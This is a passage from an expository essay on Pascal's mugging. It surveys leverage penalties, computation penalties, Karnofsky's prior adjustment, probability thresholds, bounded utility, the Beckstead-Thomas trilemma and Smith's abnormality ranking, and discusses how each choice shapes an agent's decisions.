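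*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to agents that act repeatedly and value only what they perceive. If such an agent's utility has no upper or lower limit that a program can detect, every policy has an undefined expected utility. The agent then has no basis for preferring any action over another, including keeping its wallet. A real computer would have to stop adding at some point, and its choice could depend on where it stopped.

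De Blanc suggests several solutions. The agent could value something other than its perceptions, use a utility function that no program can compute, or consider fewer hypotheses. He thought an upper limit on utility might be simplest. But even an agent with finite expected utilities may have no best plan. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent that should take a certain action eventually but always does better by waiting one more step. The paper guarantees a best plan for a version of AIXI by requiring a continuous utility function, which means roughly that two histories have nearly the same value if they agree for long enough.

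### Charging for computing time

The complexity prior does not depend on how long a program runs or how much memory it uses. A programmer could add a penalty for running time by dividing each program's weight by the number of steps it takes. Simulating 3↑↑↑↑3 people takes at least 3↑↑↑↑3 steps, so the penalty would offset the number of people promised.

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky considered a prior that penalises hypotheses for the computation they require, and commented, "a hack that solves the problem, but is it true?" A program that simulates distant galaxies needs far more computation than one that puts small lights on a painted backdrop, so an agent with this prior would favour the backdrop. It might even conclude that the universe is a rough simulation of its own mind.

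More observations might not correct the mistake, because a program could use little computation by calculating only what the agent's telescope was about to show. The penalty would also weigh heavily against quantum mechanics. With the general methods known for ordinary computers, the number of steps needed to simulate interacting particles can double with each particle added. For 300 particles that is about 2³⁰⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So this penalty protects the agent from the mugger but fails the test that strong evidence can change the agent's mind. It could also make the agent reject worthwhile long shots, since an agent that thinks other people are illusions has little reason to send them medicine.

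### How many people can decide the fate of a googolplex?

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a different penalty in reply to Yudkowsky's 2007 post. He proposed that an agent should doubt claims of large effects because few people can be in a position to affect a great many others.

If each of 1,000 people has their fate decided by exactly one person, at most ten people can each decide the fate of 100, so a person picked at random has at most a 1 in 100 chance of being one of them. In general, the chance of deciding the fate of X people is at most 1/X, however large the population. Yudkowsky allows up to ten people to share responsibility for a decision and up to ten such decisions to affect each fate, which raises the limit to 100/X. He calls a prior that falls in this way as X grows a *leverage penalty*.

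The same argument applies to Bostrom's mugger, who offers happy days to Pascal alone, if Pascal counts days instead of people. At most one day in X can be the day on which someone decides what happens on X other days.

With a prior of 1/X, a promise to save X lives is worth

X × 1/X = 1 life

whatever X is. But one life for five dollars is still about a thousand times better than a malaria net. Yudkowsky imagines a man with this prior who haggles. He offers a penny for a 500th as many lives, which he considers 500 times as probable, and walks away whistling. The sum of expected utilities doesn't converge either, because the agent can think of infinitely many such possibilities, each worth one life.

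Yudkowsky therefore combines the two penalties:

2⁻ᵏ × 1/X

Multiplying a probability of 2⁻ᵏ/X by X lives gives an expected value of 2⁻ᵏ lives. If k is 1,000 bits, the mugger's offer is worth about 10⁻³⁰¹ of a life, whatever number he names. The sum of these expected values over all programs also converges, because the programs' weights add up to at most one.

Branwen objects that the leverage penalty makes people too pessimistic about ordinary problems. Climate change may affect trillions of future people, so under the penalty humanity would have to start with a prior of around one in a trillion that it could do anything about the problem.

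Evidence can easily overcome a very small prior. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky supposes that the future could hold 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and that it depends on the roughly 10¹¹ people who have lived on Earth so far. The leverage penalty gives anyone a prior of about 10⁻⁶⁸ of being one of those people. Overcoming that prior takes only about 226 bits of evidence, and the eyes alone send the brain about a million bits a second. Anyone who looks around and sees early Earth therefore has good evidence of being there, unless many simulated people see the same thing.

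Infinite populations are a harder problem because the counting argument no longer gives a limit. If people are numbered 1, 2, 3, without end, person 1 could decide the fate of the first thousand, person 2 the fate of the next thousand, and so on. Everyone would then decide the fate of a thousand people, though nobody's fate would depend on more than one person. Yudkowsky replied that perhaps infinity causes the trouble, but some cosmologists take infinite universes seriously.

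### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, thought that ordinary statistics could deal with the mugger. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he begins with a website that ranks beers. It gives every beer the equivalent of ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66, which keeps the scores of beers with few reviews close to that average. A beer with three five-star reviews gets 3.97, while one with a hundred five-star reviews gets 4.88.

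Karnofsky applies the same idea to estimates of how much good an action will do. Suppose that, in an agent's experience, the values of actions follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates that a new action is worth X, and the error in the estimate is also normal, with a standard deviation of s. By Bayes' rule, the expected value of the action is

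X / (1 + s²)

If X is 10, the result depends heavily on how reliable the estimate is:

| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value of an estimate of 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

The mugger's estimate has no basis, so Karnofsky assumes that its error is as large as the estimate itself. Setting s equal to X gives

X / (1 + X²)

which is just under 1/X when X is large. A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001.

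The adjustment depends on the shape of the distributions. The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on the post, agreed that people should adjust estimates towards a prior but denied that a normal or log-normal prior was right for the mugger. In a *log-normal* distribution, the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, so very large values are less rare than in a normal distribution.

Ord's objection matters because an agent with a log-normal prior can still give in to the mugger. Suppose actions typically vary by a factor of 10 and estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 1,000. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the standard deviations are 1 and 3, so the adjustment divides the logarithm of the claim by 10. A claim of 10¹⁰⁰ becomes about 10¹⁰, and a larger claim would still be worth more. The agent refuses every claim, however large, only if the assumed error grows quickly enough with the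 claim. Russell reached a similar conclusion about errors in judging small probabilities, since the correction was always finite.

The normal prior has the opposite fault. It gives a value at least seven standard deviations above the mean a probability of about one in a trillion. If the agent thinks there is a one in a billion chance that it is hallucinating the evidence, it will blame a hallucination, however good the evidence looks. At 40 standard deviations the probability is around 10⁻³⁴⁹. This problem doesn't show up in Karnofsky's formula because the formula assumes that large errors are just as rare. If errors are normally distributed with a small standard deviation, hallucinations and fraud have almost no probability.

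The choice of prior also greatly affects ordinary decisions. Another commenter, David Barry, took an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that only 5% of similar charities did better. The typical cost of saving a life would then be about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities differed in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but about $260 if they differed by a factor of 10.

Karnofsky did not think people could usually write down the right prior. He trusted his intuition to combine more information than he could list, and thought a formal version might be less accurate. His method is sensible for a donor, but an agent without his intuition would still need somebody to choose the distributions.

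### Branwen's falling credence

Branwen's preferred rule makes credence inversely proportional to the promised payoff. If someone promises n times the price, the agent's credence is c/n for some constant c, so the offer's expected value is always c times the price. The agent pays if c is above 1 and refuses if it is below 1.

A programmer doesn't have to choose c perfectly. If c starts at 1.1, the agent pays the mugger, gets nothing and lowers c. After this happens enough times, the agent stops paying, which limits its losses. A mugger with real powers could raise c by offering some proof.

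Neither Baumann nor Branwen explains why credence should fall at exactly this rate. Branwen chose it because it is hard to exploit, whereas Hanson derives it from a count of people. Branwen's rule also treats the warlord too much like the mugger. Until the warlord provides evidence, her promise is worth the same fixed multiple of the price as the mugger's, even though people already know that medicine exists and that it sometimes snows.

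### The objection in *Pascal’s Muggle*

A penalty strong enough to stop the mugger may also stop the agent from learning, like the man who still refused to pay under a torn sky. Yudkowsky called someone with this problem a Pascal's Muggle, after the people in the Harry Potter books who can't do magic. The objection has five steps:

1. An agent with unlimited utility refuses the mugger at every number only if its credence in affecting X people falls at least as fast as 1/X.
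2. For a googolplex of people, the prior is then about one in a googolplex, and reaching even odds takes about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence.
3. Nobody can receive that much. A million bits a second for a century is about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits.
4. The agent will therefore never believe that it can save a googolplex of people, whatever it sees.
5. It must also reject any theory of physics that would put so many people's fate in its hands.

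The last step is too strong if the penalty comes from Hanson's argument. The count limits how many people can decide the fate of a googolplex of others, but it doesn't directly constrain the laws of physics. The man who rejected his colleague's equations for dark energy could instead accept them and conclude that he doesn't live at the start of the enormous future they allow, perhaps because he is in a simulation of that period. That conclusion is strange, but he could still use the equations to predict what telescopes will show.

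Yudkowsky had a reply to the fourth step too. The agent may never believe the mugger, but it can still act on the evidence. Suppose that, under the leverage penalty alone, its prior is 1/X, and that an opening in the sky is a billion times more probable if the mugger is telling the truth. The agent's credence rises to 10⁹/X, so the offer is worth

10⁹/X × X = 10⁹ lives

and the agent pays. If the mugger had named a larger number, the answer would have been the same. The importance of the offer depends on the strength of the evidence and not on the size of the promise.

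Adding the complexity penalty makes the agent harder to persuade. If the story takes 1,000 bits to describe, the same sight raises the value of the offer only to about 10⁻²⁹² of a life. The mugger would need to provide about 960 more bits of evidence to make the offer worth as much as a malaria net. Correctly predicting 960 tosses of a fair coin would be enough if luck were the only other explanation. But the agent would also have to consider tricks and hallucinations, as Jaynes did with telepathy.

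### Why Yudkowsky accepted the penalty but disliked it

Yudkowsky found this reasoning "a bit suspicious". For example, a man who sees a hole in the sky might hand over five dollars while insisting that the chance of the money doing any good is about a billion divided by 3↑↑↑3. It is hard to take his stated belief seriously, even though he is sensible to pay.

Yudkowsky thought he would react differently. If the sky opened, he would conclude that his prior had been wrong and listen carefully while the mugger explained how to set a better one. He argued that someone with well-judged priors should almost never see strong evidence for a specific claim they had given a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so when such evidence appears, a miscalculated prior is a better explanation than an astonishing coincidence.

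The mugger replies that if seeing the sky open would convince Yudkowsky, and that sight is only a billion times more probable if the story is true, then his credence in the story must already be around one in a billion. Multiplied by 3↑↑↑3 lives, that credence is more than enough to justify paying now, without seeing the sky open.

Yudkowsky admitted that refusing was inconsistent, but thought a mind with limited computing power could defend it. A mathematician may give a theorem a 50% chance of being true, then raise that to 90% after seeing a lemma that makes it obvious. The theorem followed from the axioms all along, but the mathematician hadn't worked out the connection. Similarly, seeing the sky open could reveal a mistake in someone's prior, but imagining it does not, so the mugger has to produce the evidence.

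Yudkowsky accepted the combined penalty because he saw no better way to make expected utilities converge, and because Hanson's argument for such a prior was the best anyone had given him. He called the proposal "weak even by my standards" and expected readers to find holes in it. He later changed his description of the problem from "semi-open" to "wide-open".

### The combined penalty on the four tests

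An agent using the combined penalty refuses the mugger however many lives he promises to save. Before he offers any evidence, the expected value of his promise is 2⁻ᵏ lives, where k is the complexity of his claim in bits. Ten bits are enough to reduce that to the expected value of a malaria net.

It can also accept the warlord's offer. The leverage penalty for deciding the fate of a million children is one in a million, or about 20 bits. Someone who has met the warlord and seen the locked storeroom has much more than 20 bits of evidence, which outweighs the penalty. Snow at dawn then has its ordinary probability, and the offer is worth ten lives.

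The result on the third test is mixed. Strong evidence changes what the agent does, but it can't bring the agent close to believing a claim about a googolplex of lives. Yudkowsky's preferred reaction would pass the test, but he admitted that he had not fully specified when an agent should stop updating and reconsider its prior.

The penalty nearly passes the fourth test, since a formula replaces the judgement of a sensible person. But no program can calculate the formula exactly. To find the shortest program that fits some data, a computer would have to determine which shorter candidates eventually produce an output and which run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this. A programmer would have to use an approximation, and would also have to define what it means for one person to decide another's fate. That is hard to define, because even a butterfly that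 changes the weather may affect everyone born afterwards.

### Is the penalty dogmatic?

Philosophers sometimes call this kind of answer *dogmatic*, because the agent starts out extremely confident that large claims are false. Critics object that probabilities should describe the world, and that an agent should work them out before deciding what to do. They consider it motivated reasoning to lower a probability because one dislikes the decision it leads to.

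Hanson's counting argument partly answers this by giving a reason for the penalty that doesn't depend on the mugger example, but it assumes that the agent should think of itself as a random member of a finite population. Karnofsky appeals to experience instead, but a lifetime of ordinary decisions provides little evidence about how often strangers control other universes.

A bolder defence is that everyone needs some assumptions they can't prove. Suppose a coin lands heads 99 times in a row. If every sequence of 100 tosses was equally probable at the start, the chance of heads on the next toss is still one half. To learn anything from the first 99, a person has to assume that simple patterns are more probable than complicated ones. They can't justify this assumption from experience without already relying on it, but they make it because they couldn't get by without it. Perhaps they may also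 assume, for the same reason, that vast influence is rare.

The comparison is fair up to a point, but more than one prior can be useful. A person who favoured simple patterns everywhere except in one pet theory could learn almost as well as someone who made no exception. There are also useful defences against Pascal's mugger other than the leverage penalty, such as capping the agent's utility or ignoring very small probabilities.

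## Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

An agent with a leverage penalty refuses the mugger because it believes him less as his number grows. It could instead keep whatever credence it has and decline to act on it when it is small enough. A *de minimis threshold* is a level of probability below which an agent leaves a possibility out of its decisions. In the simplest version, a programmer picks a number ε and the agent follows two steps:

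1. Drop every outcome with a probability below ε.
2. Scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, then choose the act with the highest expected utility.

If the agent's credence in the mugger's claim is below ε, the agent ignores the claim, however large a number the mugger names. The rule also avoids sums that don't converge. At most 1/ε mutually exclusive outcomes can each have a probability of ε or more, so the agent only adds finitely many terms. Evidence can still change the agent's decision by raising a credence to ε or above.

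### The case for a threshold

The idea of ignoring very small probabilities is about 300 years old. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) traces it to Nicolaus Bernoulli, who introduced the St. Petersburg game. Nearly all of that game's infinite expected payout comes from runs of coin tosses so long that nobody will ever see one. Bernoulli thought such cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls".

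Monton (2019) argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people who maximise expected utility in situations like this will, with high probability, needlessly end up "poor and on death's door". Kosonen imagines the same thing happening to a whole planet. Satan offers Pascal a toss of a biased coin. If it lands heads, Satan will create a vast number of happy planets. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years, and then Satan will repeat the offer. Even if Pascal accepts all 20 million offers, the chance of ever seeing heads is one in Graham's number, which is far larger than 3↑↑↑↑3. But the number of happy planets is larger still, so Pascal accepts every time, and the Earth almost certainly suffers for a billion years.

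This story undermines a common argument for maximising expected utility, which is that over a long series of bets the average return will almost certainly be close to the expected value. Pascal could play for a billion years and still almost certainly do better by refusing. Kosonen points out that the argument therefore can't show that everyone should always maximise expected utility. Its failure doesn't show that a threshold is right, though, and Kosonen finds serious problems with the versions proposed so far.

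Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a different reason. Evidence about very improbable outcomes often isn't precise enough to determine a probability, so rounding down to zero is sometimes reasonable. This argument applies well to the mugger, since nobody could say whether the probability of his story is 10⁻¹⁶ or 10⁻²⁰. It doesn't apply to 46 heads in a row, because anyone can calculate that probability exactly.

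### Which number?

In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring probabilities below 1 in 10,000. According to Kosonen, he chose this threshold because it was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which reasonable people ignore. His contemporary Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768, the difference between the chances of dying within a day at 47 and at 37, which he thought nobody would worry about. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, but thinks that people may set their own thresholds within reason.

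A more recent survey, *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging*, lists nine approaches and finds drawbacks in all of them. The most definite threshold it gives is about 1 in a billion, from the philosopher Christian Tarsney. In his argument, an agent is uncertain how much good there will be in the world regardless of what it does. It has to take a gamble only if the gamble gives at least as good a chance as refusing of reaching every level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some. Enough of this uncertainty can make ordinary good bets pass the test, but bets on tiny probabilities pass it less easily. Below about 1 in a billion, the agent may usually refuse, though it doesn't have to.

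The table compares these numbers with the chance of snow in the warlord's offer and with Pascal's credence in Bostrom's mugger.

| Threshold | Basis | Snow (1 in 100,000) | Mugger (1 in 10 quadrillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | Death within a day at 56 | Ignored | Ignored |
| 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet) | Extra risk of death at 47 compared with 37 | Counted | Ignored |
| About 1 in a billion (Tarsney) | Background uncertainty | Counted | May be ignored |
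| 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) | Personal choice, within reason | Counted | Ignored |

Kaczmarek objects that people who ignore small probabilities will pass up long shots worth taking. An agent using Buffon's threshold does refuse the warlord as well as the mugger. One using Condorcet's threshold plays the warlord's game, but if the chance of snow were 1 in 150,000, it would refuse, keeping its pocket change and giving up an expected six or seven children's lives. Monton's threshold is low enough to avoid this problem in most ordinary cases.

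However, a threshold that low gives little protection against the mugger. Pascal's credence was only five times smaller than Monton's threshold. If he had thought the mugger six times as likely to deliver, the mugger could have persuaded him as before, by promising a large enough reward. Kosonen makes the general point that an agent will give up any finite good, however large, for a big enough prize if the chance of getting it is just above the agent's threshold. A vague threshold might be less arbitrary, but a programmer would still have to specify how vague it is.

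A commenter on the survey suggested limiting the stake instead, using the Kelly formula for repeated bets. If a bet pays k times the stake with probability p, and otherwise loses it, the fraction of wealth to bet is

p − (1 − p) / k

This is never more than p, however large k is. Someone with $100,000 and a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ would pay the mugger at most a hundred-billionth of a dollar. But the formula comes from maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, which falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. Another commenter imagined a mugger who demands 90% of a person's wealth and threatens to take all but a googolplexth of it if they refuse. Maximising expected log wealth favours paying, even at odds of one in a trillion.

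### Sotala's threshold for a lifetime

Kaj Sotala tried to derive the threshold in *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015). He argued that expected value makes sense for a single bet because a person makes many bets, and the gains and losses average out. Suppose someone offers 10¹⁰⁰ happy lives, with a 10⁻²¹ chance of delivering them. A person who took one such deal every second for 60 years would make about 1.9 billion deals. The chance that none of them would succeed is 99.9999999998%, so there would almost certainly be no gains to offset the losses.

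Sotala therefore proposed ignoring a probability p if

(number of deals with probability p in a lifetime) × p < 1

The agent ignores a payoff that it should expect to see less than once in its life. He then replaced this threshold of one with a number R, the minimum expected number of payoffs for the agent to count them. A cautious agent would set R lower.

He also defined an *expected lifetime utility* (ELU) for a strategy. Suppose that an action takes t units of time, has an expected utility of u each time and pays off with probability p. An agent that lives for L units can take it L/t times. In his example, the value of always choosing that action is

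ELU = (L / t) × u, if (L / t) × p is at least R

and zero otherwise. He set L at 1,000 and R at 1 and compared three actions:

| Action | Time | Chance of payoff | Expected utility each time | Attempts | Expected payoffs | ELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/3 | 2 | 1,000 | 333 | 2,000 |
| B | 3 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10 to the power of Graham's number | 333 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹² | 0 |
| C | 5 | 1/100 | 20 | 200 | 2 | 4,000 |

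The agent should always choose C. The arithmetic is correct as long as the 2 and the 20 already include the chance of losing. In that case, a win from A is worth 6 and a win from C is worth 2,000. If 2 and 20 were the prizes themselves, A would bring in about 667 over a lifetime and C only 40.

C wins narrowly. If R were 3, the agent would ignore C and choose A. It would do the same if its lifetime were 490 units, because C would then pay off only 0.98 times on average. Sotala thought it made some sense for the threshold to depend on lifespan, since someone in constant danger should concentrate on surviving. But he wasn't sure whose lifetime to use, because a bet that nearly every individual loses might still be good for a species.

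Sotala was unsure how to set the threshold R. He suspected that 1 was too high because an agent using it would not wear a seat belt. About 1 in 100 Americans die in a car crash, so the expected number of such deaths per person is 0.01, well below 1. With R at 0.001, the agent would wear a seat belt, but it would also refuse any once-in-a-lifetime offer with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, including the warlord's. Sotala asked readers for an objective way to set R, and one replied that choosing a number below 1 just defines the mugging away.

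Another commenter hoped to profit from an "Inverse Lottery". It has 10,000 tickets, and everyone who takes one gets $1 except one person chosen at random, who has to pay $20,000. An agent that ignores chances of 1 in 10,000 would treat a ticket as a free dollar, but each ticket loses about a dollar on average, and the organiser makes $10,001 a round.

### Risks of one in a million

Gregory Lewis gives several examples of small risks that people are right to take seriously. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, so the chance of a failure on a typical flight is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Before each flight, pilots still plan what to do if an engine fails during take-off. Engine failures cause a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million, partly because of precautions like this. Astronomers look for asteroids big enough to wipe out humanity, although the chance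 of one hitting the Earth is perhaps one in a million per century, or less.

According to *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022), one drawback of excluding unlikely possibilities is that agents become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, however bad the outcome would be. For example, an airline that ignored chances below 1 in 10,000 would have no reason to make its engines any safer once their chance of failing was below that.

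Lewis's examples rule out thresholds above one in a million, but not lower ones. He accepts that probabilities as low as 10⁻⁶⁰ may need different treatment. He also notes that the size of a risk depends on how one divides it up. He estimates that crossing a road without looking carries about an 8 in a million risk of serious injury. An agent with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 would ignore this risk at every crossing. If it crossed one road a day this way for 60 years, it would have about a 16% chance of being seriously injured.

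### How finely to divide the possibilities

The same problem arises within a single decision. The philosopher Martin Smith, who would rather set the threshold by how abnormal an outcome is, gives the example of a house that may contain asbestos. Suppose that the threshold is 1 in 15,000. There are two types of asbestos, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of being in the house, and the house can't contain both. An agent that considers the types separately ignores each of them. But the chance that the house contains asbestos is

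1/20,000 + 1/20,000 = 1/10,000

which is above the threshold. Whether the agent orders an inspection depends on whether someone listed asbestos as one item or two.

A risk can fall below a threshold when it is divided into short periods. The Effective Altruism Forum's page on *Pascal's Mugging* notes that a 1 in 100 risk of human extinction per century is the same as a risk of about 1 in 5 billion per minute. Dividing a risk among many people can have the same effect. Lundgren and Stefánsson warn in *Against the de minimis principle* that a threshold may lead people to ignore even the certain death of somebody. For example, a factory that exposes a million people to a 1 in 20,000 risk of death will kill about 50 of them, though each person's risk is below the threshold.

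Sometimes every possible outcome has a probability below the threshold. Pruss (2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some large N. If N is 20,000, the average prize is about $10,000, but each prize has a probability of 1 in 20,002. An agent with a threshold of 1 in 15,000 would have to ignore every prize.

The obvious repair is to group outcomes before dropping any. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests combining neighbouring outcomes until each group's probability is above the threshold. The programmer then needs a rule for forming the groups. Cibinel argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) that some procedures for deciding which outcomes to keep bring back the fanatical verdicts the threshold was meant to prevent.

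*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives a more precise repair, called *tail discounting*. The agent ranks each option's outcomes from worst to best. It ignores an outcome if the chance of getting that or worse, or the chance of getting that or better, is below ε. In Pruss's game, it ignores only the lowest and highest prizes. If the two types of asbestos are equally harmful, it counts the whole risk, however many items are on the list.

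Tail discounting doesn't specify whether the agent should evaluate each road crossing separately or a lifetime of them together. According to Kosonen, it also leaves the agent open to a *money pump*, a series of offers that gets it to pay for something it could have kept for free. Beckstead and Thomas developed the rule to consider thresholds fairly, but they don't recommend it.

Behaviour still changes abruptly at the threshold. One of Sotala's commenters imagined a person who lives for 80 years and an event that is almost infinitely bad. If the event happens every 80.01 years on average, the person ignores it, but if it happens every 79.99 years, the person devotes their life to preventing it. Another commenter considered phasing the risk in, from no weight at 0.01 expected events per lifetime to full weight at 1. That only moves the jump to events that happen every 8,000 years, because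 when the stakes are high enough, a risk given even slight weight matters more than everything else. The commenter concluded that the solution would have to limit the stakes.

### Capping the payoff

An agent has *bounded utility* if there is some number M such that the utility of every outcome is between −M and M. The cap doesn't have to be abrupt. For example, the value of saving n lives could be

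u(n) = M × n / (n + M)

If M is a trillion, saving 1,000 lives is worth almost exactly 1,000, saving all eight billion people about 7.9 billion, and saving 3↑↑↑↑3 lives just under a trillion. At a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger's offer is worth at most 0.0001 of a life, which is less than a malaria net, and he can't improve it by naming a larger number. The warlord's offer is still worth almost exactly ten lives, so the agent plays her game.

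The programmer has to choose M, just as they had to choose ε. With M at a trillion, the agent would pay five dollars at a credence of 10⁻¹⁴. In *Expected Value Fanaticism* (2025), Kosonen notes that a very high cap can still lead to choices that seem fanatical. But the agent's behaviour changes smoothly as its credence rises, and dividing an outcome into smaller parts does not change the total. The usual axioms for maximising expected utility also require utility to be bounded, so the cap is less of a departure from standard theory than it may seem.

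The drawbacks are mainly ethical. Suppose a fair coin toss leads to 10⁴⁰ happy lives on heads and a headache for one person on tails. With the formula above, any increase in the number of happy lives adds less than 10⁻¹⁶ of a life. The agent would turn down the increase if it gave a second person a headache on tails. If bad outcomes have a cap too, the agent could similarly accept a vast number of extra miserable lives on heads in exchange for one extra lollipop on tails.

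The value of helping someone also depends on what has happened elsewhere. If distant galaxies already contain 10²⁰ good lives, one more life adds only about 10⁻¹⁶ as much as it would in an empty universe. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that greatly improving the lives of the world's poorest people could have only trivial value because things went well in remote galaxies long ago.

### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

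Beckstead and Thomas proved that any theory for comparing gambles has at least one of three unwelcome properties. They begin with a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10²¹, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

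The three properties are:

- **Timidity.** However strictly one defines a slight drop in probability, there are a finite payoff x and a slight drop from p to q that no finite payoff can make up for. A chance p of x is no worse than a chance q of any finite y.
- **Recklessness.** Take any finite payoff x, however good, and any probability p above zero, however small. Some finite payoff y is large enough that a chance p of y is better than x for certain.
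- **Non-transitivity.** For some gambles A, B and C, A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

The proof follows the devil's method, starting with any certain payoff. If a theory is not timid, slightly lowering the chance of winning and raising the payoff enough always gives a better gamble. A finite number of these steps can bring the chance down to any level above zero. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the certain payoff, which makes the theory reckless.

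An agent that maximises expected utility with no cap on utility is reckless and makes all 50,000 trades. A threshold makes the agent timid, but only when its chance of survival reaches the threshold. With Monton's threshold, it stops after 35,214 trades, when its chance of surviving the night is about 1 in 2 quadrillion. An agent with bounded utility does much better. If it values years by the formula above, with M set to a trillion, it stops after 15 trades and has a 98.5% chance of living for 10¹⁵ years.

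Beckstead and Thomas have another case in which timidity is harder to accept than in the last one, where stopping seems sensible. A machine has a 10% chance of being switched on, in which case it saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000 instead, but with a one in 100 chance that it will malfunction and save only 999. This change is clearly an improvement. The engineer repeats the offer, each time saving ten times as many people when the machine works and one fewer when it malfunctions, with the chance of malfunction staying the same. After 1,000 changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and saves nobody if it malfunctions. An agent that won't trade a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people for a 9.9% chance of saving any larger number must either reject at least one of these changes or give up transitivity.

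A reckless agent can lose money as well as its life. Kosonen's 2025 essay describes someone with a ticket for a St. Petersburg game that has slightly better prizes than usual. Whatever they win will be finite, so they will then pay $100 to swap their winnings for a ticket to the ordinary game, whose expected payout is infinite. They can foresee this and would rather pay $50 now to rule out the swap, which leaves them $50 poorer with the ticket they already had.

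An agent that gave up transitivity could accept all the devil's trades and still prefer its first ticket to its last. The devil could charge it a small fee to swap back and then repeat the trades.

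## Ignoring what is abnormal or outlandish

If a magic spell and a run of 46 heads both have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴, an agent that ignores everything below a probability threshold will treat them alike. Most people would call the spell far-fetched and the run of heads lucky. Martin Smith and Patrick Kaczmarek have each proposed a rule that lets an agent ignore far-fetched possibilities while still considering those that are merely improbable.

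Smith (2026), in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, retells two cases from Duncan Pritchard that show the difference. In both, someone has planted a bomb in a crowded place. One bomb explodes only if a particular set of numbers comes up in a fair lottery. The other explodes only if the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs, the worst team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the King spontaneously says a full sentence in Polish in his next public speech. Pritchard put the chance of an explosion at one in 14 million in each case, but he thought the lottery bomb was riskier and that anyone who had to choose should prefer the other.

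### Ranking possibilities by abnormality

Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, measures the *abnormality* of a possibility by how much special explanation it would need, given the agent's evidence, if it turned out to be true. Suppose a bus ride normally takes no more than 20 minutes. If it takes an hour, something must have interfered, such as a breakdown or roadworks. A poker player who loses with three of a kind is unlucky, but the opponent's better hand needs no special explanation.

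Each possibility has a rank, written ab, which is a whole number from 0 upwards or infinity. Rank 0 means perfectly normal. The ranks obey three rules:

- ab(W) = 0, where W covers everything that could happen.
- ab(∅) = ∞, where ∅ is a contradiction.
- ab(A or B) = min{ab(A), ab(B)}, so the rank of "A or B" is the lower of the two ranks.

The last rule holds because explaining either A or B is enough to explain why "A or B" is true. If a flat tyre has rank 2 and an earthquake has rank 6, then "a flat tyre or an earthquake" has rank 2.

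The rank of A given B is the extra explanation that A needs once B is true:

ab(A | B) = ab(A and B) − ab(B)

The ranks of unrelated events therefore add up. If the horse's win has rank 3, the football result rank 3 and the King's Polish rank 4, the explosion of Pritchard's second bomb has rank 10, while that of the lottery bomb has rank 0.

This arithmetic comes from *ranking functions*, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn developed to describe how firmly people disbelieve things and how they should change their minds. Smith applies it to the need for explanation. Ranks behave much like the exponents of very small probabilities. If A has a probability of 10⁻³ and B has a probability of 10⁻⁷, the probability of "A or B" is still about 10⁻³. If A and B are independent, the probability of both is 10⁻¹⁰.

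Smith keeps ordinary probabilities for weighing outcomes and uses the ranks only to decide which outcomes to weigh. In the version of the theory that works with *states*, meaning ways the world might be that the agent can't control, the programmer sets a threshold t and the agent drops every state with a rank above t. If S₁ to Sₙ are the states that remain, the value of an action A is

NDEU(A) = [Pr(S₁) × u(A, S₁) + … + Pr(Sₙ) × u(A, Sₙ)] / [Pr(S₁) + … + Pr(Sₙ)]

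NDEU stands for *normic de minimis expected utility*. "Normic" is Smith's word for what depends on normality. The division scales up the remaining probabilities, as it does with a probability threshold.

In one of Smith's examples, a stranger demands a wallet and threatens to order a nuclear strike if refused. Smith supposes a one-in-a-billion chance that this is true. The ranks and the other figures below are invented, with utility measured in wallets.

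| | He is bluffing | He has a knife and will use it if refused | He can order a strike and will do so if refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Probability | about 0.99 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁹ |
| Hand over the wallet | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Refuse | 0 | −20 | −10¹³ |

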